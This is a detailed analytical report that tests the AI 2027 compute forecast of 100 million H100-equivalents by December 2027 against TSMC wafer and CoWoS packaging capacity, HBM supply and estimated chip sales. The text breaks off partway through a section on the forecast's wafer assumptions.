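# Checking the AI 2027 compute forecast against chip foundry and memory capacity plans

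## The AI 2027 compute forecast and the parts of an AI chip

AI 2027 is a forecast of AI development, told as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and they published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit Kokotajlo directs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time its AI systems surpass people at every task. The story has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which it slows. In a note added in November 2025, the authors wrote that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median dates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the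 aim was to tell the most plausible story possible at that level of detail, and acknowledged that vaguer claims are more likely to come true.

The figures for OpenBrain's chips come from a supplement by Dean, who specializes in forecasting AI chip production and usage for the AI Futures Project, according to the group's *About Us* page. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the total computing power of the world's AI chips to grow tenfold, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 processors in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The leading developer would be using the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100s.

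Dean gives each part of the supplement a status label. The part on chip production is labelled "Uncertain but informed", and Dean says the forecast is based on public information. Dean also describes the parts on production and on the distribution of chips among companies as relatively independent of the story, while the later parts depend far more on AI improving as fast as it does in the story. A reader could therefore accept the chip numbers and reject the superintelligence plot, or the reverse. The production forecast still depends slightly on the story, because Dean raises the performance of the average chip in 2027 about a tenth above trend to account for AI companies in the story starting to automate the design of specialised chips. Without that adjustment, the output for 2027 would be 55 million H100-equivalents instead of 60 million.

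*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, put progress on quantitative measures overall at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, but found compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. That is mildly encouraging for Dean's forecast, but it is an early result, since 85 million of the H100-equivalents in the forecast are produced in 2026 and 2027.

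### The production table

Dean measures computing power in units of the H100, the Nvidia processor that most AI developers wanted in 2023 and 2024. One H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the peak processing performance of one H100, so a newer chip that performs 2.5 times as many operations a second counts as 2.5 H100e. Chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance do not count. The unit ignores memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished AI model. Dean accepts this and treats processing performance as a strong proxy for both training and running models.

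Dean's production forecast has four rows that matter here:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance density of the average chip made (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (H100-sized dies) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Yearly output (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at year-end (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

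Performance density is processing performance per unit of chip area. The second row gives that area in H100-sized dies. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the H100's covers about 814 square millimetres. The third row is the first multiplied by the second, apart from rounding. For example, 25 million dies at 2.4 times the H100's density make 60 million H100e. The stock is every AI chip in existence at the end of the year, so it grows with each year's output and shrinks as chips are retired. Dean assumes that chips last roughly four years and that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023.

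The figures for 2023 and 2024 are retrospective estimates. Dean estimates that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and about 3 million in 2024, roughly 60% of the market in each year, and that Google's in-house processors made up much of the rest.

### How the forecast grows

The growth comes from better chips, which contribute 1.35x a year, and more chips, which contribute 1.65x. Multiplied together, these give 2.23x a year, which Dean rounds to 2.25x.

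The 1.35x is a historical trend measured by the research group Epoch AI, and Dean checks it against Nvidia's product line. The H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its successor, the B200, performs 2.5 times as many, and Dean projected that the later Rubin generation would perform six times as many as the H100. But the Rubin processor would have about 2.4 times the H100's silicon area, so the gain per unit of area is 6 ÷ 2.4, or 2.5x over three years, which is 1.36x a year. Nvidia announced firmer details of Rubin shortly before the supplement appeared, and Dean notes that the forecast does not yet include them.

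The 1.65x takes more judgement. An AI chip needs logic wafers (the silicon discs that processor dies are cut from), advanced packaging to join the parts, and high-bandwidth memory. Whichever of the three expands slowest limits the number of finished chips. Dean treats packaging and memory as the limits. Packaging capacity had reportedly grown 2.5x from 2023 to 2024, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates the business, had announced plans for 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expects TSMC to beat those plans and double its capacity every year. Dean also chooses 2x for memory, where production lines had expanded 2.5x in 2024 and the largest supplier, SK Hynix, projected demand growth of 1.6x. Dean then divides each annual doubling by 1.2, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gives about 1.65x a year.

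Dean's final growth rate of 1.6x a year is more optimistic than the suppliers' 1.6x, which comes before any allowance for difficulty. If capacity had grown at the suppliers' rate, dividing by 1.2 for difficulty would have left chip area growing by only 1.33x a year, to about 13 million H100-sized dies in 2027, compared with 25 million in the table. Nearly half of the table's chip area for 2027 therefore depends on Dean's expectation that the suppliers would expand faster than they were projecting in early 2025.

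Logic wafer supply does not affect the forecast's growth rate before 2028. Dean assumes TSMC has plenty of wafers, since AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant lines in 2023. Dean expects a shortage to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25x a year, but only after 2027.

The forecast's choice of limits looks right, at least for 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a dataset on what goes into AI processors, covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers. In 2025 they used an estimated 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, 87% of TSMC's advanced packaging and only 10% of its advanced logic capacity. Packaging was a tighter limit than memory until early 2025, and memory was tighter afterwards. It is less clear whether logic capacity will remain ample. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that logic will become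 a more serious constraint over the next few years, as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

### From wafer to finished accelerator

A Blackwell GPU, the Nvidia accelerator that followed the H100 generation, begins as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. TSMC, a foundry that manufactures chips to other companies' designs, builds the circuits on the wafer. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* lists the stages as layering, patterning, etching and dicing. Blackwell uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes, N5, and Rubin uses the 3-nanometre family, N3. Here, "leading-edge wafer" means a wafer made with N5, N3 or the newer N2. Samsung also makes wafers for Nvidia, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), but TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's advanced capacity.

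Dicing cuts the wafer into dies. A wafer has enough area for 87 dies of the H100's size, but because it is round, only a little over 60 whole ones fit. The yield is the share of dies that work, which Epoch AI puts at 50 to 85% for advanced processes. Yield falls as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Dean more cautiously assumes 28 working H100-sized dies per wafer, fewer than half of those that fit. Each Blackwell GPU needs two dies, both about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

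Other factories make the high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of memory dies stacked 8, 12 or 16 high and wired together vertically so that a lot of data can reach the processor at once. SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea, and Micron makes it in Taiwan and Japan. A Blackwell GPU carries eight stacks. Together they hold 192 gigabytes in the B200 and 288 in the later B300, so each stack has grown from 24 gigabytes to 36. Forecasts of memory supply can differ a good deal depending on whether they count stacks, gigabytes or dollars.

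TSMC combines dies and memory stacks in a process it calls CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. The result is a package, the finished accelerator. TSMC processes many interposers together on a wafer-sized unit called a CoWoS wafer, which is separate from the logic wafer that the dies came from. One CoWoS wafer produces anywhere from a few packages to a few dozen, with fewer fitting when each package holds more dies and memory.

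Packaging has its own yield. Epoch AI uses 95 to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat less for the more complex version in Blackwell, and the headline figure in Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, is above 98%. The last few percent matter more than one might expect, because a failed package takes its good dies and its memory with it. Packaging yield therefore enters all three of the conversions from packages to components:

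- Logic wafers = packages ÷ (sets of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- CoWoS wafers = packages ÷ (packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM stacks = packages × stacks per package ÷ packaging yield

Epoch AI uses the first two in this form and does the memory calculation in dollars. For example, making a million packages, each with two H100-sized dies and eight HBM stacks, would take about 73,000 logic wafers and 8.2 million stacks. This assumes Dean's 28 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 98%.

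Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reports that TSMC's Arizona plant, which makes Blackwell dies, sends its entire output some 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging because TSMC has no CoWoS lines anywhere else. The contractor Amkor plans to start packaging in Arizona in early 2028, and SK Hynix plans to produce HBM in Indiana from the second half of that year, both too late to add to the stock of December 2027.

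Capacity that starts up in the last weeks of 2027 cannot contribute to accelerators sold that year. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between the completion of a logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator, and about eight weeks between the start of packaging and the sale. An accelerator sold on the last day of 2027 would then need its logic wafer finished by about 22 October and its packaging started by early November.

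### What a capacity figure means

The industry measures plant capacity in wafers per month (wpm). Most published figures describe the end of a year, and when capacity is growing quickly, the year-end rate is well above the year's average. For example, the estimates of CoWoS capacity that Epoch AI collected run from 35,000 to 40,000 wpm at the end of 2024 and from 65,000 to 75,000 wpm at the end of 2025. If capacity rose steadily between the midpoints of those ranges, it averaged about 54,000 wpm in 2025, or 645,000 wafers over the year. Multiplying the year-end midpoint by twelve gives 840,000 wafers, which is 30% too high.

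Guidance is what a manufacturer itself says about its future capacity or spending. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so its guidance on CoWoS is almost entirely qualitative. Asked in October 2025 to quantify its CoWoS plan for 2026, management declined, according to VectorShift's summary of the call, and said only that capacity was very tight and that TSMC was working to narrow the gap. Nine months later, the chief executive, C.C. Wei, was still calling it "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Such statements are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't provide a capacity figure to use in calculations.

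The wafer counts come from analysts and TSMC's equipment suppliers. In July 2026 Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributed the 200,000 wpm figure to "market chatter". Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the same outlet, cites equipment makers who say that TSMC had planned 110,000 wpm for the end of 2026 but would pass 130,000. They regard 200,000 for 2027 as a low figure, and optimists in the market expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. The two reports amount to one source because they come from the same outlet, and the equipment makers have an interest in a large expansion. But the reports are more recent than the 90,000 to 110,000 that Epoch AI uses for the end of 2026, and the gap suggests how quickly such estimates go out of date.

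Logic wafers are easier to estimate. TSMC reports its revenue by process every quarter, as in its *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), and an analyst can divide that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI divides $8 billion of 3-nanometre revenue by $20,000 and gets 400,000 wafers. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated 385,000. The difficulty of estimating memory is in between. SK Hynix and Micron disclose some of their HBM sales, though not consistently, and Epoch AI fills the gaps with estimates of each company's market share.

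This report checks whether the production lines that TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have planned can make the chips in Dean's forecast. The hardest year is 2027, for which the table lists 25 million H100-sized dies. The conversion goes from the stock of 100 million H100e to yearly output, and then to silicon area using performance density. Yields and chip specifications then determine how many leading-edge wafers, packages, CoWoS wafers and HBM stacks are needed, and each is compared with planned capacity. The leading developer's 15 to 20 million H100e come last because they are a share of what the factories can deliver.

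## From a stock of H100-equivalents to yearly chip output

Factories have capacities per month or per year, whereas the forecast's 100 million H100e is a stock. Converting one into the other takes a single subtraction. A year's output equals the stock at the end of the year, minus the stock a year earlier, plus any chips that retired in between. For 2027 that is 100 million minus 40 million, or 60 million before retirements, and 60 million is also the output in Dean's table. The earlier years don't match as well:

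| Year | Previous stock plus the year's output (H100e) | Dean's stock at year-end (H100e) | Missing (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9M | 8.5M | 0.5M |
| 2025 | 19.5M | 18M | 1.5M |
| 2026 | 43M | 40M | 3M |
| 2027 | 100M | 100M | 0 |

Retirements explain part of this. If the roughly 2 million H100e from before 2023 had all retired by the end of 2025, they would account exactly for the chips missing in 2024 and 2025, although with Dean's four-year life, chips made in 2022 should have lasted into 2026. Retirements don't explain the 3 million missing in 2026, because the next-oldest chips, the 2 million made in 2023, aren't due to retire until 2027. The 2026 gap is probably due to rounding. To one significant figure, 43 million is 40 million, which is also roughly what 18 million becomes after one year at Dean's headline growth rate of 2.25x a year.

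Chip retirements make little difference to the December 2027 stock, because production grows so fast that about 60% of that stock is made in 2027. With a four-year life, the stock is everything made from 2024 to 2027, which is 5 + 11 + 25 + 60 = 101 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data gives a range of three to six years for a typical chip's life. A three-year life would make the stock 96 million, and a six-year life a little over 103 million. The output to test is therefore 60 million H100e, and no reasonable assumption about retirements moves it by more than a few million.

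Dividing output by performance density gives the chip area in Dean's table, 9 million H100-sized dies for 2025 and 25 million for 2027. The only mismatch is 2026, where the division gives 15.2 million and the table has 16 million. Output has to rise 5.5x between 2025 and 2027, which is roughly a 2.8x increase in chip area multiplied by a 2x increase in performance density. If density reached only 2.2 in 2027, which is the trend value without Dean's allowance for AI-designed chips, 60 million H100e would need 27 million dies.

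### Which months of production count

Dean labels the stock "available", which could mean chips that companies have bought or chips that are running. The two differ by the time it takes to install the chips. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and later that year said "within weeks". Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a one-quarter delay as its main assumption and two quarters as a slower case.

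Counting chips as they are sold is closer to Dean's own method, which builds the stock from estimated shipments. On that reading, the output for 2027 is everything sold between 1 January and 31 December. The parts are older. With Epoch AI's lags of about ten weeks for logic and eight for packaging and memory, the relevant production periods are:

- for logic wafers, late October 2026 to late October 2027
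- for CoWoS packaging and HBM, early November 2026 to early November 2027

Both periods have already begun. The lags are approximate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data gives ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for memory. Longer lags would exclude more of the capacity that manufacturers plan to add late in 2027. If a supplier's capacity doubles every year, moving the twelve-month window eight weeks earlier reduces the output inside it by about 10%.

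Requiring the chips to be running by the end of December is stricter than requiring them only to be sold by then. If installation takes a quarter, companies would have to buy the last chips by the end of September 2027, which means finishing the logic wafers by late July and starting packaging by early August. At the forecast's growth rate of 2.4x from 2026 to 2027, output in the twelve months to September is about 20% lower than in calendar year 2027. The stricter version better reflects what OpenBrain could compute with in December 2027, and the sold version is generous to the forecast.

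Some chips also wait in storage. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 processors at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers, pending export approval. An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so these chips amounted to 0.7 million H100e that had already used wafers, memory and packaging without appearing in sales. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia's inventory was $21.4 billion at cost, including $8.8 billion each of finished goods and work in process. As a chip company grows, it needs more inventory, so factories have to make somewhat more chips than it sells.

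### How the unit changes the number of chips

A chip's peak performance, and so its value in H100e, depends on the precision of the numbers it works with. Dean compares chips by total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 runs at about 1 petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations a second, on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, so it gets the same score either way. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most of the sales figures below, instead compares chips by their 8-bit performance.

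This has hardly mattered for chips sold so far, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Epoch AI counts a B200 as 2.53 H100e, and Dean, using 16-bit performance, counts it as 2.5. Epoch AI also includes chips too weak for Dean's count, such as the H20, a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Such chips added only about 0.1 million H100e in 2025.

The choice would matter a great deal for a chip with much larger gains in 8-bit performance than in 16-bit performance. The table below compares Dean's projected Rubin GPU, which has 2.4 times the H100's silicon area, with a hypothetical chip of the same size that runs at 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit and 16 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit.

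| Chip and number format | H100e per GPU | GPUs needed for 60M H100e | H100-sized dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's Rubin, 16-bit: 6 petaFLOP/s | 6 | 10M | 24M |
| Hypothetical chip, 16-bit: 4 petaFLOP/s | 4 | 15M | 36M |
| Hypothetical chip, 8-bit: 16 petaFLOP/s | 8 | 7.5M | 18M |

The last two rows describe the same die, but factories would have to make twice as many if the target were in 16-bit units. (Dean's Rubin needs 24 million dies instead of 25 million because its density is 2.5, slightly above the 2.4 that Dean uses for the average chip.) The choice of unit matters as much as any yield or capacity figure. It also affects how to read future sales data. If 8-bit performance improves faster than 16-bit performance, a count like Epoch AI's could reach 100 million H100e while factories made far less silicon than Dean forecast.

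Dean's density of 2.4 is a sensible baseline because it comes from the forecast and gives a requirement near the middle of this range.

### Sales in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, compared with Dean's forecast of 18 million. About 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. So Dean's forecast was slightly low for chips sold and somewhat high for chips in operation.

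These are estimates, because chip companies rarely disclose how many units they sell. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated chip prices, and it estimates the number of Google's in-house processors, TPUs, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals extend about 1.5x in either direction. Some of its revisions have also been large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a 36% increase in the estimate of the TPUs' computing power in January 2026. In March, after Amazon disclosed a figure for its Trainium2 processor, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, which removed about 0.7 million H100e.

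Nvidia's own shipment figures provide one good outside check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the Blackwell generation, both excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell counts for about 2.5 times as much as a Hopper, so using Huang's figures instead would add roughly 0.9 million H100e. Epoch AI's total for Nvidia is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

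Production in 2025 beat the forecast by more than the stocks suggest. For the first three quarters, Epoch AI provides estimates for each chip, and for the fourth, Voronoi's *Ranked* gives totals by designer in the same 8-bit unit. With the lower figure for Trainium2, the year's output was as follows:

| Designer | Output in 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.9M |
| Google | 2.8M |
| Amazon | 0.7M |
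| AMD | 0.7M |
| Huawei | 0.5M |
| Total | 13.7M |

This is 25% more than the 11 million in Dean's table. The total agrees with Epoch AI's statement that the stock tripled during the year, since tripling to 20 million means adding about 13.3 million. The stocks differ less than the outputs because Dean started from a higher base. He put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's data imply that companies had bought only about 6.7 million by then.

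For the end of 2026 the forecast is 40 million. Starting from 20 million, the industry had to sell another 20 million during the year, or 5 million a quarter. It had sold 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, so even modest growth would be enough. There are several ways to guess where the year will end:

- Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If that continued through 2026, sales would come to about 33 million H100e and the stock would reach 53 million.
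- The largest cloud companies' capital spending was growing about 70% a year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together those rates give 2.2x, which implies sales of about 30 million and a stock of 50 million.
- In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. Applied to the 12 million H100e sold by the middle of 2025, this gives about 31 million by the middle of 2026. If sales in the second half merely matched the 11 million this implies for the first half, the year would end at 42 million.

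A stock of about 50 million therefore seems the best guess, with 42 million as a cautious lower figure, and both are above the forecast. There are signs that growth has slowed, though Epoch AI says the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, so most of the year's growth had to come from Blackwell and from other designers. Broadcom's TPU shipments have grown unevenly. They were about 1 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026, hardly more than Google's 976,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and then doubled to 2 million in the third quarter.

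If the stock does reach 50 million at the end of 2026, the industry would need to make about 52 million in 2027 to reach 100 million, including 2 million to replace the chips made in 2023. That is less than Dean's 60 million. It is 1.7x an output of 30 million in 2026, while the full 60 million is 2x, and either would be slower growth than the industry has recently managed. This is decent evidence for the forecast, but past growth doesn't show that there are enough factories to double output again, so 60 million remains the figure to compare with their capacity.

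The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast, reached a similar view of 2025 with less data, grading compute growth as mostly on pace. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions in its review were about compute. The review's overall figure of roughly 65% first averages the predictions within each category, so that compute doesn't dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, which suggests that the compute predictions did better than the rest. The largest training run may have been an exception. The group's best guess was that nobody had yet used more compute on a single run than OpenAI had for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was very unsure of this. The size of one run also depends on how a company divides its chips among tasks, so it is weak evidence of how many chips the factories made.

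### Chips that TSMC does not make

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend processors come from a separate manufacturing chain that developed after American export controls cut the company off from TSMC. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Huawei accounted for about 6% of the AI chips made in 2025. Its share of the total computing power in the table above was about 4%.

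Only chips made in China should be subtracted from the requirement, and there are fewer of these than chips used there. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of all AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China, including China's own production. The Nvidia chips within that 10% still needed TSMC's wafers and packaging.

Dean expects Chinese factories to make large quantities of chips by 2027, about three years behind Nvidia in quality, but gives no separate figure for them. Assuming that their share stays at 4% is fairly generous, because Chinese output would have to grow from 0.5 million H100e in 2025 to 2.4 million in 2027, while Bloomberg reported a plan for Huawei to double production of its main processor in 2026. Removing that 4% leaves 57.6 million H100e for TSMC in 2027, or 24 million H100-sized dies at a density of 2.4. This may slightly overstate TSMC's part, since chips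 three years behind need more silicon for the same performance and would therefore account for more than 4% of Dean's 25 million dies.

### Two ways to count the components

Two methods can turn those 24 million dies into wafers, packages and memory stacks.

A **bottom-up conversion** starts from a chip's specifications. It takes the number of dies and memory stacks in each package, the number of units that fit on a wafer and the share that work, and puts them into the three formulas given earlier. If every package were the size of Dean's Rubin, with 2.4 times the silicon of an H100, 24 million dies would make 10 million packages. A reader can change any single input and see the effect. But the method needs specifications and yields for chips that are only starting to ship, and small errors multiply. It can also miss components that didn't end up in chips sold, such as those in prototypes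 and growing inventories.

A **2025-based conversion** divides the components that chip designers used in 2025 by the chip area made from them to get an amount per H100-sized die, then multiplies that by 24 million to get the requirement for 2027. The 2025 data already include actual yields and waste. But the method assumes that a square millimetre of AI silicon will need as much packaging and memory in 2027 as it did in 2025, which would be wrong if, for example, designers put more memory beside each die.

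The 2025-based conversion needs a figure for chip area in 2025. Epoch AI's component data cover only the four American designers, so Huawei's output has to come out, which leaves sales of 13.2 million H100e that year. Sales are the wrong quantity to divide by, however, because some of the components used in 2025 went into chips sold early in 2026. To allow for the delay in packaging and memory, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the components in a quarter's sales to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter. The components used in 2025 therefore went into a third of the chips sold in the first quarter, all of those sold in the next three, and two-thirds of those sold in the first quarter of 2026. Assuming that sales grew from 4.38 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.5 million in the following one, in line with growth of 2.5x a year, the output that matches the components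 is:

(⅓ × 2.45) + 2.78 + 3.59 + 4.38 + (⅔ × 5.5) = 15.2 million H100e

At Dean's density of 1.22 for 2025, this is 12.5 million H100-sized dies. Nvidia's sales suggest that 1.22 is about right. In the first three quarters it sold about 2.06 million Blackwell GPUs with two dies each, 0.68 million H100s and H200s with one, and 0.53 million H20s, also with one. These contained 5.3 million dies and supplied 6 million H100e, a density of 1.12. Without the H20, which has little performance for its area, the density is 1.23. Accounting for the slightly longer delay for logic wafers would raise the 12.5 million to 12.8 million, too small a change to justify a separate figure.

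Supplying 24 million dies in 2027 would therefore take 1.9 times the components that the four companies used in 2025. The multiple would be 2.2 if we divided by 2025 sales instead, which came to 10.8 million dies.

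## Leading-edge wafers: the requirement and TSMC's capacity

TSMC would have to supply about 24 million H100-sized dies for the chips sold in 2027. Counted in dies instead of packages, the formula for logic wafers is:

wafers = dies ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A), where d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the usable area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI excludes a 3-millimetre ring at the edge of the wafer, which leaves a usable diameter of 294 millimetres. For an 814 mm² die, this gives 83 − 23, or about 60 dies per wafer.

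At a yield of 50%, 30 of the 60 dies work, and at 85%, 51 do. Dean's 28 working dies correspond to a yield of 47%, just below Epoch AI's range. The table uses a packaging yield of 98% and removes 4% of each year's dies for Chinese production.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-sized dies from TSMC | 8.6M | 15.4M | 24M |
| Wafers at 85% die yield | 173,000 | 307,000 | 480,000 |
| Wafers at 50% die yield | 294,000 | 522,000 | 816,000 |
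| Wafers at Dean's 28 working dies | 315,000 | 560,000 | 875,000 |

The requirement for 2027 is therefore 480,000 to 875,000 wafers, and Dean's yield assumption gives the highest figure. That figure would rise to about 955,000 if performance density reached only its trend value of 2.2.

### Checking the conversion against 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 3.83 million 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. The four American designers used about 10% of them, or 383,000. Their estimated $7 billion of spending on logic that year would buy a similar number, about 390,000 at $18,000 each. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI puts the share at 12% of a smaller total, 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, which is 384,000 to 420,000. The total is smaller because that analysis assumes a 16-week delay between wafer and sale, so it counts more of 2024's lower output. The 10% and 12% estimates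 therefore imply similar numbers of wafers, though both rely on the same chip sales data.

Both are higher than the 315,000 in the table, mainly because the industry made more chips in 2025 than Dean forecast. The 383,000 wafers produced about 12.5 million H100-sized dies, or 33 per wafer. Dean's assumption gives 27 after packaging losses, so it looks somewhat pessimistic. Scaling the 383,000 wafers used in 2025 by 1.9, the growth in dies from 2025 to 2027, gives a requirement of about 730,000 wafers.

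TSMC's accounts suggest this could be too low. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), management said AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of the year's $122 billion revenue, or roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. Some of that paid for packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS, while TSMC's revenue from all advanced packaging was slightly over 10% of its total, or about $12.5 billion. Subtracting either packaging figure from the AI accelerator revenue leaves $8 billion to $15 billion for wafers, enough for about 460,000 to 830,000 at $18,000 each.

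The two counts may not conflict, because TSMC has AI customers besides the four that Epoch AI covers and may include supporting chips in its category. The higher count, used as a stress test and multiplied by 1.9, implies about 1.6 million wafers in 2027, more than twice the main estimate.

### What TSMC can make

The first two columns below are Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, based on TSMC's revenue from each process and prices of $20,000 for an N3 wafer and $17,500 for an N5 wafer.

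| TSMC wafers (estimates) | 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 1.28M | 400,000 | 550,000–650,000 |
| N5 | 2.17M | 580,000 | 530,000–630,000 |

The last column applies the same method to newer results. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion. N3 contributed 33% of wafer revenue, N5 28% and N2 8% (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Wafers probably made up about 85% of total revenue, as they did in late 2025. The upper figures assume that wafer prices hadn't changed since 2025, and the lower figures assume that they had risen 20%. An analyst on TSMC's January call put the annual rise in its average wafer price at around 20%, although part of that came from customers moving to newer processes.

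By these estimates, N3 output rose from about 130,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to between 180,000 and 220,000 in the third quarter of 2026. The lower end is probably more accurate, because SemiAnalysis's N3 counts for 2025 were 4 to 12% below Epoch AI's.

TSMC also puts its capacity growth at about 25% a year for N3 from 2022 to 2027, and about 70% a year for N2 and its derivative A16 from 2026 to 2028.

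TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025 and planned in January 2026 to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Management pointed to the high end of that range in April (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). It planned to spend 70 to 80% of the money on advanced processes. TSMC kept the range in October, but it had spent only $40.6 billion by the end of September (张, *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*). To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $13.8 billion in the third.

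Little of this money will produce wafers in time for the forecast. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the 2026 budget would add almost nothing to output that year and only "a little bit" in 2027. TSMC expected the large increase in 2028 and 2029. For the same reason, the $75 billion to $90 billion that analysts forecast TSMC will invest in 2027 will barely affect the stock of compute that December.

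The fab schedule confirms this. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but in April it announced three more N3 fabs. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the October earnings call with a transcript, gives the latest dates for volume production:

- Tainan, Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona: third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned
- a further fab in Tainan, announced in October: first half of 2028
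- Japan: 2028

Only the first Tainan fab can contribute much before the late-October cutoff for chips sold in 2027. Wei has said a new fab needs another one to two years to reach full output. Until late 2027, most of the growth in N3 capacity has to come from existing buildings, where TSMC is raising productivity and converting N5 equipment to N3.

On the October call, Wei said TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction, compared with the four or five it usually builds at once. He said the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

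### Dean's premise about wafers

Dean expected wafers to be plentiful until 2028, based on an estimate that TSMC made about 2.5 million N5 and N3 wafers in 2023. At 28 working dies each, those wafers could have supplied 70 million H100-sized dies, and AI chips used about 2 million, or 3%. (The production table lists 3 million dies for that year, or 4%.) Some lines were also reportedly running at only 70% of capacity. Dean concluded that AI chips would need at most about 40% of capacity by 2027, even if TSMC added none. With the 15% annual expansion he expected, 25 million dies would take about 20%.

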